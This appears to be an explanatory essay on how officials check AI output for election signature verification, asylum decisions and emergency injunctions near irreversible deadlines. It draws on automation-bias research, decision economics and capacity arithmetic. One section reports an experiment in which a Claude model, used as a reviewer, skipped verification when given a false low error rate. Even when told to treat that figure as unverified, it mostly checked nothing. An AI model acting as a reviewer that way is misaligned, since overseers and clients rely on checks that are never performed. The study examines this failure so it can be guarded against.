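# Using AI assistance in institutional decisions that become irreversible at a fixed deadline

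## The three decisions and the problem they share

Public bodies must make some decisions by a fixed date and can undo them afterwards only with difficulty or not at all. Three examples are certifying an election, refusing an asylum claim, and granting or denying an emergency injunction, which is a court order that a judge issues before there is time for a full hearing. Officials now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work, including flagging doubtful items, summarising long documents, searching for relevant rules and drafting text. A person is supposed to check the results before they take effect, but time pressure puts that check in doubt.

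Suppose a mail ballot reaches the election office of Washoe County, Nevada, on the Saturday after a Tuesday election. It can still count because the state accepts ballots with an Election Day postmark until 5 p.m. that Saturday (Neugeboren, 2026, *What to know about Nevada accepting mail ballots after Election Day*). Software compares the signature on the envelope with those in the voter's file and doesn't find them similar enough to pass, so staff must check it themselves. If two of them doubt the signature, the office contacts the voter, who has until 5 p.m. on Monday, the sixth day after the election, to confirm it, according to Washoe County's *Automatic Signature Verification*.

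An envelope with the same shaky signature that arrived two weeks earlier would need the same examination, but staff would have sixteen days to examine it, phone the voter and try again. For Saturday's envelope they have two days, one of them a Sunday, and no one can reverse a wrong rejection made on Monday evening. Asylum rulings and emergency injunctions can present the same problem. The person checking the AI has less time as the decision gets closer to being final, and a mistake missed late is hard to correct.

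### Who decides, and what the AI does

American election-night results are unofficial. *Election Results, Canvass, and Certification* (2026), a public guide from the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), describes how they become official. In the canvass, officials reconcile the ballots with the number of voters and make sure every valid vote is in the totals. Certification is the written statement that those totals are true and accurate. Depending on the state, and sometimes the county, a board, a county auditor or a secretary of state signs it. In Nevada, the county commissioners complete the canvass and have the county clerk certify it, according to *Nevada Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026), a legal guide from the American advocacy group Protect Democracy. The secretary of state and justices of the state supreme court then also canvass the vote for nonlocal races,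 such as those for Congress.

AI is used much earlier, to check the signatures on the envelopes. Signature software is simpler than a chatbot. It scores how alike two signatures are and compares the score with a threshold. San Bernardino County, in California, says that its software does not determine whether a signature is valid, and that trained staff compare by hand any signature that scores too low. Washoe County's system also refers low scores to staff and never rejects a signature by itself. The office contacts the voter only if at least two workers find "multiple, significant and obvious" differences, as Neugeboren (2026) reports in *Here's how Nevada's mail and in-person voting works*. But the software can in effect accept a signature by itself, because a signature that clears the threshold moves on towards counting, and no person looks at it unless it falls into the sample that a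 bipartisan team audits each day.

People who claim asylum ask a state to protect them from persecution they say they would face at home. In the United Kingdom, civil servants in the Home Office, the interior ministry, decide these claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two tools that help them with the reading. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of the claimant's interview. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises official information about the country the claimant left. Alex Norris, the responsible minister, called it a chat-based interface in a written answer headed *Asylum* (2026). *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a critical investigation by the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that the Home Office now uses both tools in every asylum decision.

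An injunction orders someone to do something or to stop doing it. Courts grant one in an emergency when waiting for a trial would make the trial pointless, for example because the owner will have demolished the building or the government will have deported the claimant. The quickest form is the temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until a fuller hearing and which a judge can sometimes grant without hearing the other side. The judge usually works from papers the lawyers prepared in a hurry. American courts ask whether the applicant is likely to win the case and would suffer irreparable harm without the order, and they weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. A refusal can be as final as a grant, since a judge who declines to stop a demolition has in practice decided the case. Some judges and their clerks use AI to search for precedents, summarise the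 papers and write a first draft. Lawyers use it too, so AI-written text can reach a judge who has never used AI.

Formally, then, the AI seldom decides. Norris (2026), in a later answer also headed *Asylum*, told Parliament that decision makers cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim and that it is "an aid to case working". But such an aid still determines much of what the decision maker sees. A legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration-law information service, objects that both asylum tools create new text for the decision maker, whereas an index would only point to the existing record. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* adds that this kind of text can omit facts that matter to the claim.

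The four uses of AI differ in how much work it takes to check them, which will matter a good deal when time is short. An election worker can check a flag on an envelope by looking at a handful of signatures, and a clerk can check the cases cited in a draft order by looking them up. A summary is much harder to check. A caseworker can verify what it contains by finding the passages in the transcript, but can discover what it omits only by reading the transcript, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. It is hard for the same reason to notice that a search has missed the relevant policy, or that a draft has left out the other side's best argument.

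### Following the machine, and following its silence

Psychologists named this danger long before language models existed. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied pilots whose cockpits had filled with computers that calculated routes, monitored the instruments and diagnosed faults. These aids were usually right, and the researchers wanted to know what happened when they were wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes one simulation in which an automated checklist advised pilots with an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defines automation bias as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In plainer terms, it is the tendency to follow a machine's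 output, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, without checking the available evidence.

A person who acts on wrong advice from a machine makes a commission error. A person who misses a problem because the machine did not flag it makes an omission error. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that separated the two cleanly. Students steered a symbol with a joystick while monitoring four gauges and a map, and an automated aid told them when to press a button. On a few occasions the aid gave no prompt although an event needed a response, and students who did nothing made an omission error. On a few others the aid prompted an action that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students who followed the prompt made a commission error. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map could not. The experiment needed those reliable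 instruments because an error counts as automation bias only if the person had better evidence available.

Both errors can occur in all three institutions. An election worker makes a commission error by treating the software's referral as a sign that the signature is false, when an older signature in the file would have explained the difference. A caseworker makes one by copying a wrong date from a summary and holding the inconsistency against the claimant. A judge makes one by signing a draft that relies on a case that does not support it. Omission errors are harder to notice. If the summary leaves out a threat that the claimant described, a caseworker who could have opened the transcript but did not never learns of it. A false signature that the software passes is slightly different, because no employee reviews the envelope unless it is in the audit sample. Outside that sample, the error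 comes more from the system and its threshold than from anyone's inattention.

Writers often use "overreliance" interchangeably with "automation bias". *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of experiments, traces overreliance to trust that exceeds the system's actual accuracy, and treats automation bias as a direct consequence of overreliance. In its simplest sense, overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and experimenters can measure it as the share of wrong advice that people accept. By that measure, someone can overrely without any bias, for instance when nothing in the file contradicts the advice. People also discard good advice after seeing a system fail, so a reviewer who often overrules the AI is not necessarily careful.

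Researchers disagree about why people follow a machine into error, and the answer affects how much extra time would help. One explanation is that people save effort by relying on the machine's cue instead of searching for themselves. Another is that they trust the machine too much, and may prefer its answer to their own even with the evidence in front of them. Jovchevski and colleagues draw on these explanations to distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the machine without consulting accessible evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which the person has attended to that evidence and still follows the machine. They consider the weak form a kind of negligence and the strong form an unwarranted surrender of judgment. An extra hour might be enough to correct the error of a caseworker who has not opened the transcript, but it would probably do less for one who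 has read it and still believes the summary.

One objection to calling strong automation bias a bias is that a reviewer who is unsure of her own judgment, and has usually found the system right, may be deferring rationally. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly where a system reliably outperforms people on tasks they cannot verify. But they answer the general objection with the example of a loan officer who thinks, without being confident, that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. An AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with such incomes, but he follows the score because it has served him well in the past. His lack of confidence does not excuse him, since he had a specific reason to distrust this score. The reply is persuasive for the loan officer,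 but it depends heavily on what he knew. If nobody has told a caseworker where the summaries tend to fail, she has no such reason, and the fault looks more like her employer's.

Deadlines complicate the definition. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise of the role could, with proper effort, recognise that it contradicts the machine. If the workload makes this impractical, the evidence is not accessible, and the resulting error may not count as automation bias. Romeo and Conti, though, list time pressure among the influences that make automation bias more likely. The two positions are compatible, because a tight schedule can tempt people to skip checks they have time for, and a tighter one can leave no time to check at all. These cases need different remedies, because training in scepticism may help an official who had twenty minutes to check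 the evidence and did not, but it would not help one who had only twenty seconds.

### A review and a signature

Meaningful review is a check by a person who has the time, evidence, skill and authority to reach a different result from the AI. Evidence means the source itself, such as the envelope or the transcript, and not only the AI's account of it. Skill, for an election worker, includes knowing that handwriting changes with age and illness. Authority is easy to overlook because officials often have it on paper. In a survey cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think tools that predict reoffending were particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. A judge in that position is allowed to depart from the score but has a good personal reason not to. Even all four conditions together do not guarantee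 meaningful review. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system meaningfully.

A signature at the end of a process is different from a review, and election certification is the clearest example. Protect Democracy's *Election certification explained* states that certification is not meant to find errors or verify the count. The signers attest to checks that other people have already made. Nevada law gives them no discretion to refuse, and for good reason, because dozens of local officials across the United States refused to certify results or threatened to after the 2020 presidential election. The most visible signature in the process therefore comes from people who are deliberately given no authority to reach a different result. The human review of the signature software happens days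 earlier, with the two employees who handle the envelope.

In asylum and injunction cases the same person reviews and signs, but the signature does not prove that the review took place. The minister's assurance that the summarisation tool cannot decide a claim does not establish how much of the transcript the decision maker read. The blog post *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the summary as what the decision maker "actually reads", and points out that claimants may correct the interview record but never see the summary. If caseworkers rely on the summary alone, they have the authority to disagree with it but lack the evidence they would need to do so.

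A careful review and an empty one leave much the same record: a name, a time, and an outcome that agrees with the AI. Agreement proves little, because a good system is usually right and a careful reviewer would usually agree with it. Speed would ordinarily reveal an empty review, but near a deadline everyone works fast and has an honest reason to. Events that might have exposed a mistake, such as a voter coming in to confirm a signature or a full hearing of the case, may happen too late to change the result or not at all. The public can hardly tell whether anyone opened the files, though it can see whether the office finished on time.

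## Working out what becomes final, and when

A decision often becomes final before or after the date an official signs it. The Washoe County voter with the shaky signature has until 5 p.m. on the Monday after the election to act, days before the county commissioners certify the results. A judge who refuses to stop a demolition can change her mind next week, but the building will be gone by then. An office planning a human check of AI output needs to know the last moment when the check could still change the outcome, and plan backwards from there.

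Four questions help to find that moment. What is the finality date, after which nobody can fully undo a wrong decision? What is the default outcome, meaning what happens by law or in practice if nobody has decided when the deadline passes? What remedy survives afterwards? And which error is harder to undo, a wrong yes or a wrong no? For the three decisions followed here, the answers are roughly these:

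| | Election | Asylum claim | Emergency injunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finality date** | For a questioned ballot, the end of the cure period; for the result, the end of recounts and contests | Removal from the country | The event the applicant wants to stop |
| **Default outcome** | The ballot stays out of the count; a court can order officials to certify | The claimant waits | The event goes ahead |
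| **Remedy afterwards** | Recount, lawsuit or, for a seat in Congress, a decision by the chamber itself | Appeal or judicial review from abroad, then return | Appeal or damages, often too late to restore what was lost |
| **Error harder to undo** | Counting an invalid ballot | Refusing a valid claim | Usually refusing a justified order |

### Ballots, results and seats

American states allow very different amounts of time to certify election results. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, counts 42 states with a legal deadline for the final, statewide certification. Two of them require it within a week of a general election, and thirteen allow up to three weeks. MultiState, a government-relations consultancy, counts 41 states with such a deadline, seven that tie certification to an event, such as the end of a recount, and two, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island, that set no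 deadline for the final step.

After Arizona's election of 3 November 2026, county boards had until Thursday 19 November to finish their canvass, and the secretary of state had until the following Monday to complete the statewide one, according to Protect Democracy's *Arizona Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026). A margin of 0.5 per cent or less triggers a recount, which a court must order promptly, but the recount does not move the secretary's deadline. In a very close race, the state can therefore complete its canvass before anyone knows who won, and the court names the winner later.

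Muller (2026), in *Certifying Election Results*, explains that certification can be provisional and changes if a contest (a lawsuit over the result) alters the outcome. In many states, certification also starts the period in which a losing candidate can bring a contest. A missed deadline does not leave a county without a result for long. When the supervisors of Cochise County, Arizona, refused to canvass the 2022 midterm results, the secretary of state and a group of voters sued on 28 November. A judge ordered the canvass on 1 December, and the supervisors complied. If they had defied the order, the court could have appointed someone else to do the work.

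Presidential elections have a firmer deadline, because voters formally choose electors, who then choose the president. According to PolicyRisk's *Certificate of Ascertainment of Appointment of Electors*, federal law requires each state to issue a certificate naming its electors at least six days before they meet. The electors meet on the Tuesday after the second Wednesday in December, so in 2028 the certificate is due by 13 December and the meeting is on the 19th. Congress counts the electors' votes on 6 January. Under the statute, as published by Justia, the certificate is "conclusive in Congress" unless a court orders the state to issue or revise one before the electors meet. A candidate with a good legal claim therefore has until the meeting to obtain a court order, even after the state has issued its certificate.

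Disputes over seats in Congress can continue after the state certifies the result, because each chamber judges the elections of its own members. Politicians therefore control any remedy at that stage. According to Talking Points Memo's *TPM's Comprehensive Guide To How Senate Swing States Certify Their Elections* (2026), the Senate settles such disputes largely by custom, whereas statutes govern the states' procedures.

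All of these procedures protect the result of an election, but they do much less to protect individual ballots, which is where signature software matters. To keep votes secret, staff separate each mail ballot from the envelope bearing the voter's name before counting it. After that, nobody can find and remove a ballot that came with a false signature. A rejected ballot stays in its envelope, and a court can still order officials to open it. In the contest over Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, a court had 351 rejected absentee ballots opened and counted in April 2009, five months after the vote, because a few hundred votes separated the candidates. In an ordinary race, the Washoe County voter has no realistic prospect of such an order after the Monday deadline.

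Wrongful acceptance is harder to undo than wrongful rejection, and signature software can make that error without any person's involvement, by passing a false signature that falls outside the audit sample. Any check on accepted signatures therefore has to happen before the office opens the envelopes. An office could still reasonably decide that wrongful rejection is the worse error, because the voter loses their vote altogether.

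### Refusal, appeal and removal

An asylum refusal can usually be appealed, but it becomes hard to undo once the claimant has been removed from the country. Lawyers call an appeal suspensive if the state may not remove the claimant while the appeal is pending, and non-suspensive if it may. Under the British tribunal's procedure rules, a person refused inside the country ordinarily has 14 days to appeal, and an appeal made in time is suspensive. A claimant who misses the deadline can ask the tribunal to accept a late appeal, but must give a reason and is not automatically protected from removal in the meantime.

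The Home Office can remove that protection by certifying a claim as "clearly unfounded". Since June 2022, a claimant whose claim is certified has had no right of appeal. The claimant can still seek judicial review, but the judge considers whether the decision was lawful and does not simply decide the claim afresh. Starting a judicial review doesn't automatically stop a removal, so the claimant may also need an emergency order. If an AI summary omits a threat that the claimant described in an interview, a tribunal judge may still hear about it from the claimant months after an ordinary refusal, while the claimant is still in the country. When the refusal is certified, the caseworker who relied on the summary may be the last official to consider the facts before the flight.

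The European Union has a faster version for some people who claim asylum at its external border, including those from countries whose citizens rarely receive protection. Under the Asylum Procedure Regulation, which has applied since June 2026, this border procedure can last at most twelve weeks from registration, including the appeal. Claimants typically have five to ten days to appeal. Most have no automatic right to stay during the appeal, but they have at least five days to ask the court for permission, and the state may not remove them until the court has ruled on that request. If the twelve weeks run out, the state must generally let the claimant enter the country while the case continues. This default favours the claimant and gives officials a strong reason to finish in time.

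The British government has proposed a much looser time limit. EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making* reports a plan for the tribunal to decide certain appeals within 24 weeks "where reasonably practicable". The plan covers people who receive accommodation support and foreign offenders who are not in detention. When the plan was announced, appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average and had no set limit. If the tribunal missed the target, the appeal would stay pending and the claimant would stay in place, so 24 weeks would not be a finality date. The target could still reduce the time a judge has for each file, but a wrongly refused claimant would also wait about half as long for a correction.

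Wrongly granting asylum also does harm, including wasted public money and, occasionally, danger to others. But the Home Office can still reach the person and can revoke refugee status, for instance if the claimant obtained it by deception. If it wrongly refuses asylum and removes someone, that person may end up in prison, in hiding or dead.

### The event behind an emergency order

American federal courts limit the effects of a hasty restraining order. Under Rule 65 of the civil procedure rules, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, a judge can issue one without notifying the other side only if immediate and irreparable injury would otherwise follow before that side can be heard. The order lasts at most 14 days, though the judge can extend it once for good cause by the same period, or for longer if the restrained party agrees. The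 restrained party can ask the court to dissolve the order on two days' notice. The applicant must also put up money as security to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong, although the federal government is exempt.

An applicant whom the judge wrongly refuses has none of this protection. A refusal does not expire, and nobody has put up money to cover the harm it causes. In federal court, the applicant ordinarily cannot appeal the refusal of a temporary restraining order unless it amounts in practice to refusing an injunction. The deadline that matters to this applicant is set outside the court, such as the departure of a deportation flight, the hour of an execution or the day a new law takes effect. The applicant loses if the judge has not ruled by then.

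These events differ in what a court can still remedy afterward. Nothing can be remedied after an execution, while a demolition leaves a claim for money. If a law takes effect at midnight, an order issued the next afternoon still protects people from then on, though it may not help someone whom officials turned away that morning. Occasionally the irreversible error is granting an order, as when a judge wrongly forbids a demonstration planned for the eve of an election. The order's 14-day limit doesn't help those demonstrators, because the occasion will have passed by the time it expires.

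### Whether a removed person can come back

Removal is the hardest of these events to classify, because in principle the person can return. The US Supreme Court relied on that possibility in *Nken v. Holder* (2009). Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, had claimed asylum in 2001 and lost after an immigration judge found him not credible. He later tried to reopen the case, saying that persecution had become more likely. He also asked an appeal court for a stay, which would suspend his removal while it considered the matter. Before 1996 most people in his position got a stay automatically, because an appeal ended once the person left the country. Congress then let appeals continue from abroad and abolished the automatic stay.

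The appeal court refused Nken's request without comment. The Supreme Court sent the case back, holding that the test was much the same as for other emergency orders, not the stricter one the lower court's precedents required. But it also said that removal, though a serious burden, was "not categorically irreparable", because people could continue their cases from abroad, and those who won could return and recover their former immigration status. The opinion, in the version FindLaw publishes, cites the government's own brief for this. The Court had little other evidence. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in a separate opinion that no party had supplied figures on how many stays courts granted or how many of those applicants eventually won.

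The brief had said that the government helped such people return "by policy and practice". Three years later, after campaigners had sued for the emails behind that sentence, the Office of the Solicitor General (2012), which represents the government in the Supreme Court, wrote to correct it. There had been no established procedure, and officials had handled the few cases individually. Returning people had to pay their own fares and could go straight back into detention. Anyone not needed at the new proceedings would probably not have come back at all. The Office conceded that some people who won in court had faced "significant impediments" to returning, and that it was not confident the process had worked as consistently as its brief implied. By then immigration officials had issued a written directive on returns.

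The Office still maintained that the Court was right in principle, because return can give effective relief. That is a fair reading of what the Court wrote, but it doesn't show how often return actually happens. In May 2012, a group of advocates that included the National Immigrant Justice Center asked the Court to remove references to the supposed policy from its opinion, according to the Center's page *Nken v. Holder*. The sentence about return remains in FindLaw's text of the opinion. According to a later report published by NYU School of Law, which argues the immigrants' side and covers the years to 2014, the government kept assuring courts that its return policy made stays unnecessary while knowing the policy was deficient.

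The case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia tested the remedy under far more public attention. An immigration judge had ruled that the government could not deport him to El Salvador, where a gang had threatened his family. In March 2025 the government deported him there anyway, and he was held in a notoriously brutal prison. The government conceded an "administrative error", according to the Supreme Court news site SCOTUSblog. A federal judge, Paula Xinis, ordered his return by a fixed deadline. On the day of the deadline, Chief Justice John Roberts paused the order so that the Court could consider it. On 10 April the Court ruled that the government must "facilitate" his release. According to SCOTUSblog's *Noem v. Abrego Garcia*, the judge's deadline had passed by then, but the rest of her order stood, subject to clarification.

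Abrego Garcia came back in June, almost three months after his removal, to face a charge of human smuggling. ABC News' *A timeline of key events in Kilmar Ábrego García's fight* (2026) reports that officials then tried to deport him to a series of African countries, and that a judge dismissed the smuggling case after finding evidence of "vindictive prosecution". The Justice Department challenged that ruling. In November 2026 he left voluntarily for Spain. His lawyer described the departure as temporary, and Abrego Garcia hopes to rejoin his family in Maryland after Donald Trump's presidency, according to PBS News' *Ábrego García, a Salvadoran mistakenly deported by U.S., goes to Spain* (2026).

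The Supreme Court corrected the legal position within a month of the deportation. Bringing the deported man back took about two more months, and no later order could undo his time in prison. He also had the help of an admitted error, lawyers and national publicity, which most deported people lack. Before treating an error as reversible, an office assessing how final its decisions are should therefore check the record of each remedy, including how many people have used it and how long it took.

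### What waiting is worth

Economists argue that irreversible choices deserve extra caution when more information is on its way. The reversible option then has additional value, because it lets the decision maker use that information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) reached this result in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considers whether to develop a natural area now or preserve it for the time being. Claude Henry (1974) independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

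Suppose that damming a valley is worth 10, and that leaving it alone will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal odds. Leaving it alone is worth 9 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the dam. A planner who can wait until the valley's value is known will build the dam if that value is 0 and keep the valley if it is 18, for an average of 14. Waiting is therefore worth 4, even though today's best estimate favours building. Henry argued that planners who replace an uncertain future with a single best estimate will choose the irreversible option too often.

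The argument for waiting holds only if the planner will know more next year. An official likewise gains nothing by holding a decision back for a week and then signing it without opening the file.

For AI-assisted decisions, the information comes from human review. Suppose 10% of decisions are wrong and each wrong one causes a loss of 100, in whatever unit the office uses. Without review, the expected loss per decision is 10. A review that catches 60% of the errors leaves 4% of decisions wrong and reduces the expected loss to 4, so it is worth 6 per decision. Delaying for review is worthwhile only if the delay causes a loss of less than 6, counting staff time and the harm of waiting. In general, the value of a review is the error rate times the detection rate times the loss per error. If the delay causes a loss of 3, the review has to catch more than 30% of the errors to be worthwhile.

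Remedies reduce the review's value because they reduce the loss from an error that slips through. If a later appeal reliably repaired half the damage, the loss per error would be 50 and the review would be worth only 3. But if only one wrong decision in five reached the appeal, the average loss would still be 90 and the review would be worth 5.4. The government's correction in *Nken* mattered because a court that overestimates how often people return will underestimate the value of pausing a removal.

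Reviewers sometimes change correct decisions. If they did this to 2% of the correct decisions, at a loss of 50 each time, the value of the review would fall from 6 to 5.1. How bad each error is relative to the other also affects the decision itself. If refusing a valid asylum claim is nine times as bad as granting an invalid one, an official who wants to minimise expected harm should refuse only when the chance that the claim is valid is below 10%.

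Judge Richard Posner proposed a similar calculation for injunctions in 1986. A judge should grant one if the harm to the applicant from a wrong refusal, multiplied by the chance that the applicant is right, exceeds the harm to the other side from a wrong grant, multiplied by the chance that the applicant is wrong. An applicant with a 30% chance of winning who stands to lose 100 would get an order against an opponent who stands to lose 20, since 30% of 100 is 30 and 70% of 20 is only 14. Courts don't fully follow this formula. In *Nken* the Supreme Court required more than a mere possibility of success, and Justice Kennedy added that even a strong showing of irreparable harm cannot replace that requirement. One reason for such limits is that the inputs are guesses, and a large enough estimate of the harm would justify almost any order.

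The calculations above also assume that the review finishes in time. If it might not, and the default outcome is harmful, signing without a check can be the better choice. For example, a judge might have to decide whether to stop a removal, with the same figures as before but a one-in-five chance that the flight leaves before she has finished checking an AI-drafted order. The expected loss is 4 if she finishes and 50 if the flight leaves first, since some of the people on board should have stayed. Starting the check therefore has an expected loss of 13.2, which is worse than the 10 she would expect from signing at once. With a default this harmful, the full check is better only if the chance of running out of time is below about 13%.

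If the removal could not go ahead until she had ruled, she would finish the check even when she ran late. The expected loss from missed errors would still be 4, and a delay might add only 2, for the extra days of uncertainty. With the same one-in-five chance of missing her target, her average loss would be 4.4, and she should carry out the check unless it causes more than 5.6 in other losses. Either way, she needs to estimate how long the check will take before she starts it.

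## Calculating whether there is enough time for review

An office can work out before the rush begins whether it will have time to check the AI's output. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a test for fields such as patent examination and litigation, where mistakes can do severe or irreversible harm. Let V be the number of items that need review, L the time one proper review takes, and C the reviewer time available before the deadline. Review is possible only if

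V × L ≤ C

When V × L is larger than C, the deadline is binding. Some items then go unreviewed, or staff hurry through all of them.

Naito calls the test an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The arithmetic is safe enough, because staff cannot do 321 hours of work in 300 hours. The weak point is L, because an office can always pass the test by deciding that a shorter review is good enough. The office therefore needs to measure how long careful staff take and at what pace they start to make mistakes. Naito suggests plotting daily workload against the errors found later, and keeping the workload below the point where errors begin to rise. The estimate of C should also allow for fatigue, since people check less well at the end of a long shift.

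Reviewers miss more errors when they hurry. If the AI processes V items with an error rate of p, and reviewers catch a share d of the errors, then V × p × (1 − d) errors survive review. For example, an AI that is wrong on 5% of 1,000 items makes 50 errors. A careful review that catches 80% of them misses 10, while a hurried one that catches 50% misses 25. The office's records contain only the errors that reviewers caught, which number 40 after the careful review and 25 after the hurried one, so a manager who judged the AI by the number of corrections would wrongly conclude that it had improved.

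How quickly detection falls as review time shrinks depends on the task. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a study of the time AI saves, borrows a formula from the mathematics of naval search. A reviewer who looks steadily for t minutes finds an existing error with probability 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is five minutes, finding 80% of errors takes about eight minutes per item, and finding 50% takes about three and a half. For the 1,000 items above, the total is 133 hours at the 80% rate and 58 hours at the 50% rate. The shorter review saves 75 hours but misses 15 more errors, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error takes less than five hours to correct. An error that nobody can correct does far more harm than the loss of five hours' work.

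### An election office with 300 hours

Suppose a county receives 60,000 mail ballots and its software refers 10.7% of the envelopes to staff, a rate discussed later with the other evidence on signature software. Staff then have 6,420 signatures to compare. At an average of three person-minutes per comparison, including the second worker's time on doubtful signatures, the work takes 321 hours. Five people who compare signatures for six hours a day over ten days have 300 hours. The office is 21 hours short, so 420 envelopes will not get a proper review.

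The office could easily eliminate this shortfall by adjusting the software to refer only 10% of envelopes. Staff would then have 6,000 comparisons to make, which would take exactly 300 hours, so the office would pass the capacity test. But the change would remove 420 of the least certain cases from review, and these envelopes would pass without a human check unless they were in the audit sample.

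The office could also underestimate L by counting only the time spent judging each envelope. Naito counts the response to a judgment as part of the reviewer's load, and here the response is to contact the voter. If one referred envelope in ten needs a ten-minute phone call, the average time per envelope rises from three minutes to four and the total from 321 hours to 428.

These totals assume that the envelopes arrive early enough for staff to spread the work over the ten days. Suppose 36,000 of the 60,000 arrive in the last two days. The 3,852 referrals among them would need about 193 hours at three minutes each, not counting phone calls, but the five workers have only 60 hours. They could properly review 1,200 envelopes and leave 2,652 unreviewed, or spend 56 seconds on each.

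In the first eight days the same five people had 240 hours for 128 hours of work. They could not spend the 112 spare hours checking envelopes that had not yet arrived, so the shortfall at the end is 133 hours, although the totals for the whole schedule showed only 21. An office therefore has to apply the test from each day onward as well as to the whole schedule. The work left over plus the work still to come must fit into the hours that remain.

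This county would need about sixteen people instead of five on the last two days, and would have to train the extra eleven beforehand. If it cannot find them, it has to choose which envelopes to check, for example by sampling.

### Why faster drafting can leave less time per case

AI that speeds up drafting raises V without raising C. A person can now produce a long, fluent application in minutes, but the official who receives it reads no faster. Until recently, the effort of writing limited how much people submitted, so many institutions could deal with everything they received without planning for the volume.

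Naito collects evidence that this limit is weakening. Across more than two million preprints (research papers posted before peer review), authors who started using language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and no patent office can train examiners that quickly. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, though a single month's figures could have other causes.

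Of the three decisions, emergency orders are the most exposed to this, because AI makes it easy to file a long application with many citations, and the judge or a clerk still has to look up every case. AI does not raise the number of ballots, which depends on the number of voters, but it does change the share of envelopes that election staff examine. The number of asylum claims likewise depends mainly on how many people seek protection, but AI can lengthen the papers that accompany a claim and so raise L.

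An office can also create the problem itself by using AI to write its own drafts. Suppose an official needs four hours to read a case and write it up, and so finishes ten in a 40-hour week. AI takes over the writing, and properly checking its draft against the file takes 90 minutes. The official can now properly check and finish 26 cases a week. But the drafts appear within minutes, and a manager who notices this may set a target of 35. That leaves less than 69 minutes for each case, almost a quarter less than a proper check needs.

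AI can help with checking too, for instance by linking each sentence of a summary to the passage it came from. That lowers L, and hiring more reviewers raises C. Naito objects that such gains happen once, whereas the workload may keep growing. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity and then holding it level postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. This matters for courts and patent offices over several years, but much less for a county planning a single election.

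Naito proposes limiting what enters review. People who submit unusually many or unusually complex documents would wait longer, and reviewers would stop after a fixed number of hours and carry the rest over. This protects the quality of each review in an office that can let a queue build up. It doesn't work when documents would still be in the queue on the date the decision becomes final, such as the end of the cure period or the departure of a deportation flight.

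### Reviewers who have the time and don't use it

Even when an office has enough time for review, the review can be poor, because reviewers decide for themselves how carefully to check. Lijo tested how reviewers' beliefs about the AI's accuracy affect that decision, using AI models as the reviewers instead of people.

Each draft was a short financial brief with nine figures about three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer, a version of Anthropic's Claude, could look up lines in the companies' official statements one at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and an error that reached the client counted as ten hours lost. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worth making if the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

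In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer this, it looked something up in all 40 reviews and no wrong figure reached the client. When Lijo told it that the drafter erred only 3% of the time, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews and caught about a quarter of the errors, so 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure.

The reviewer reasoned correctly from a false error rate. At 3%, skipping the check loses 18 minutes on average, which is less than the 27 minutes the check takes. At the true rate, skipping it loses 180 minutes. The reviewer could also recognise errors, since it corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed one. A warning did not help much. In another set of 40 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called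 the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

Lijo says the experiment shows nothing directly about people. It tested one model, which was given its costs explicitly. A human reviewer might do a check from conscience when the calculation is against it, or skip one from boredom when the calculation supports it. The result applies more directly to managers. A manager who sets the time allowed per item from a supplier's accuracy figure is doing the same calculation as the AI reviewer, and will make the same mistake if the figure is wrong.

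An office can guard against that by measuring the error rate on its own cases. Lijo uses the standard statistical rule that an office needs about 3/x checked items in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below x. That is 67 items for 4.5% and about 300 for 1%. The items should include work from the last days before a deadline, because an error rate measured in a quiet month may understate the rate for papers that lawyers wrote overnight.

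More accurate AI doesn't necessarily leave fewer errors behind either. In Lijo's model, a reviewer stops checking when the time a further search is expected to save no longer justifies the time it takes. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find and ten minutes to repair, and wastes ten hours if missed. If the AI is wrong in 10% of drafts, the best review lasts about 12 minutes. If it is wrong in 1%, the best review lasts less than one minute. In both cases an error survives in about 0.85% of drafts, because checking stops being worthwhile at that rate. Fewer errors survive in this model if they are easier to find or if the reviewer treats a missed error as more harmful. A public body whose errors become irreversible has good reason to treat them as more harmful.

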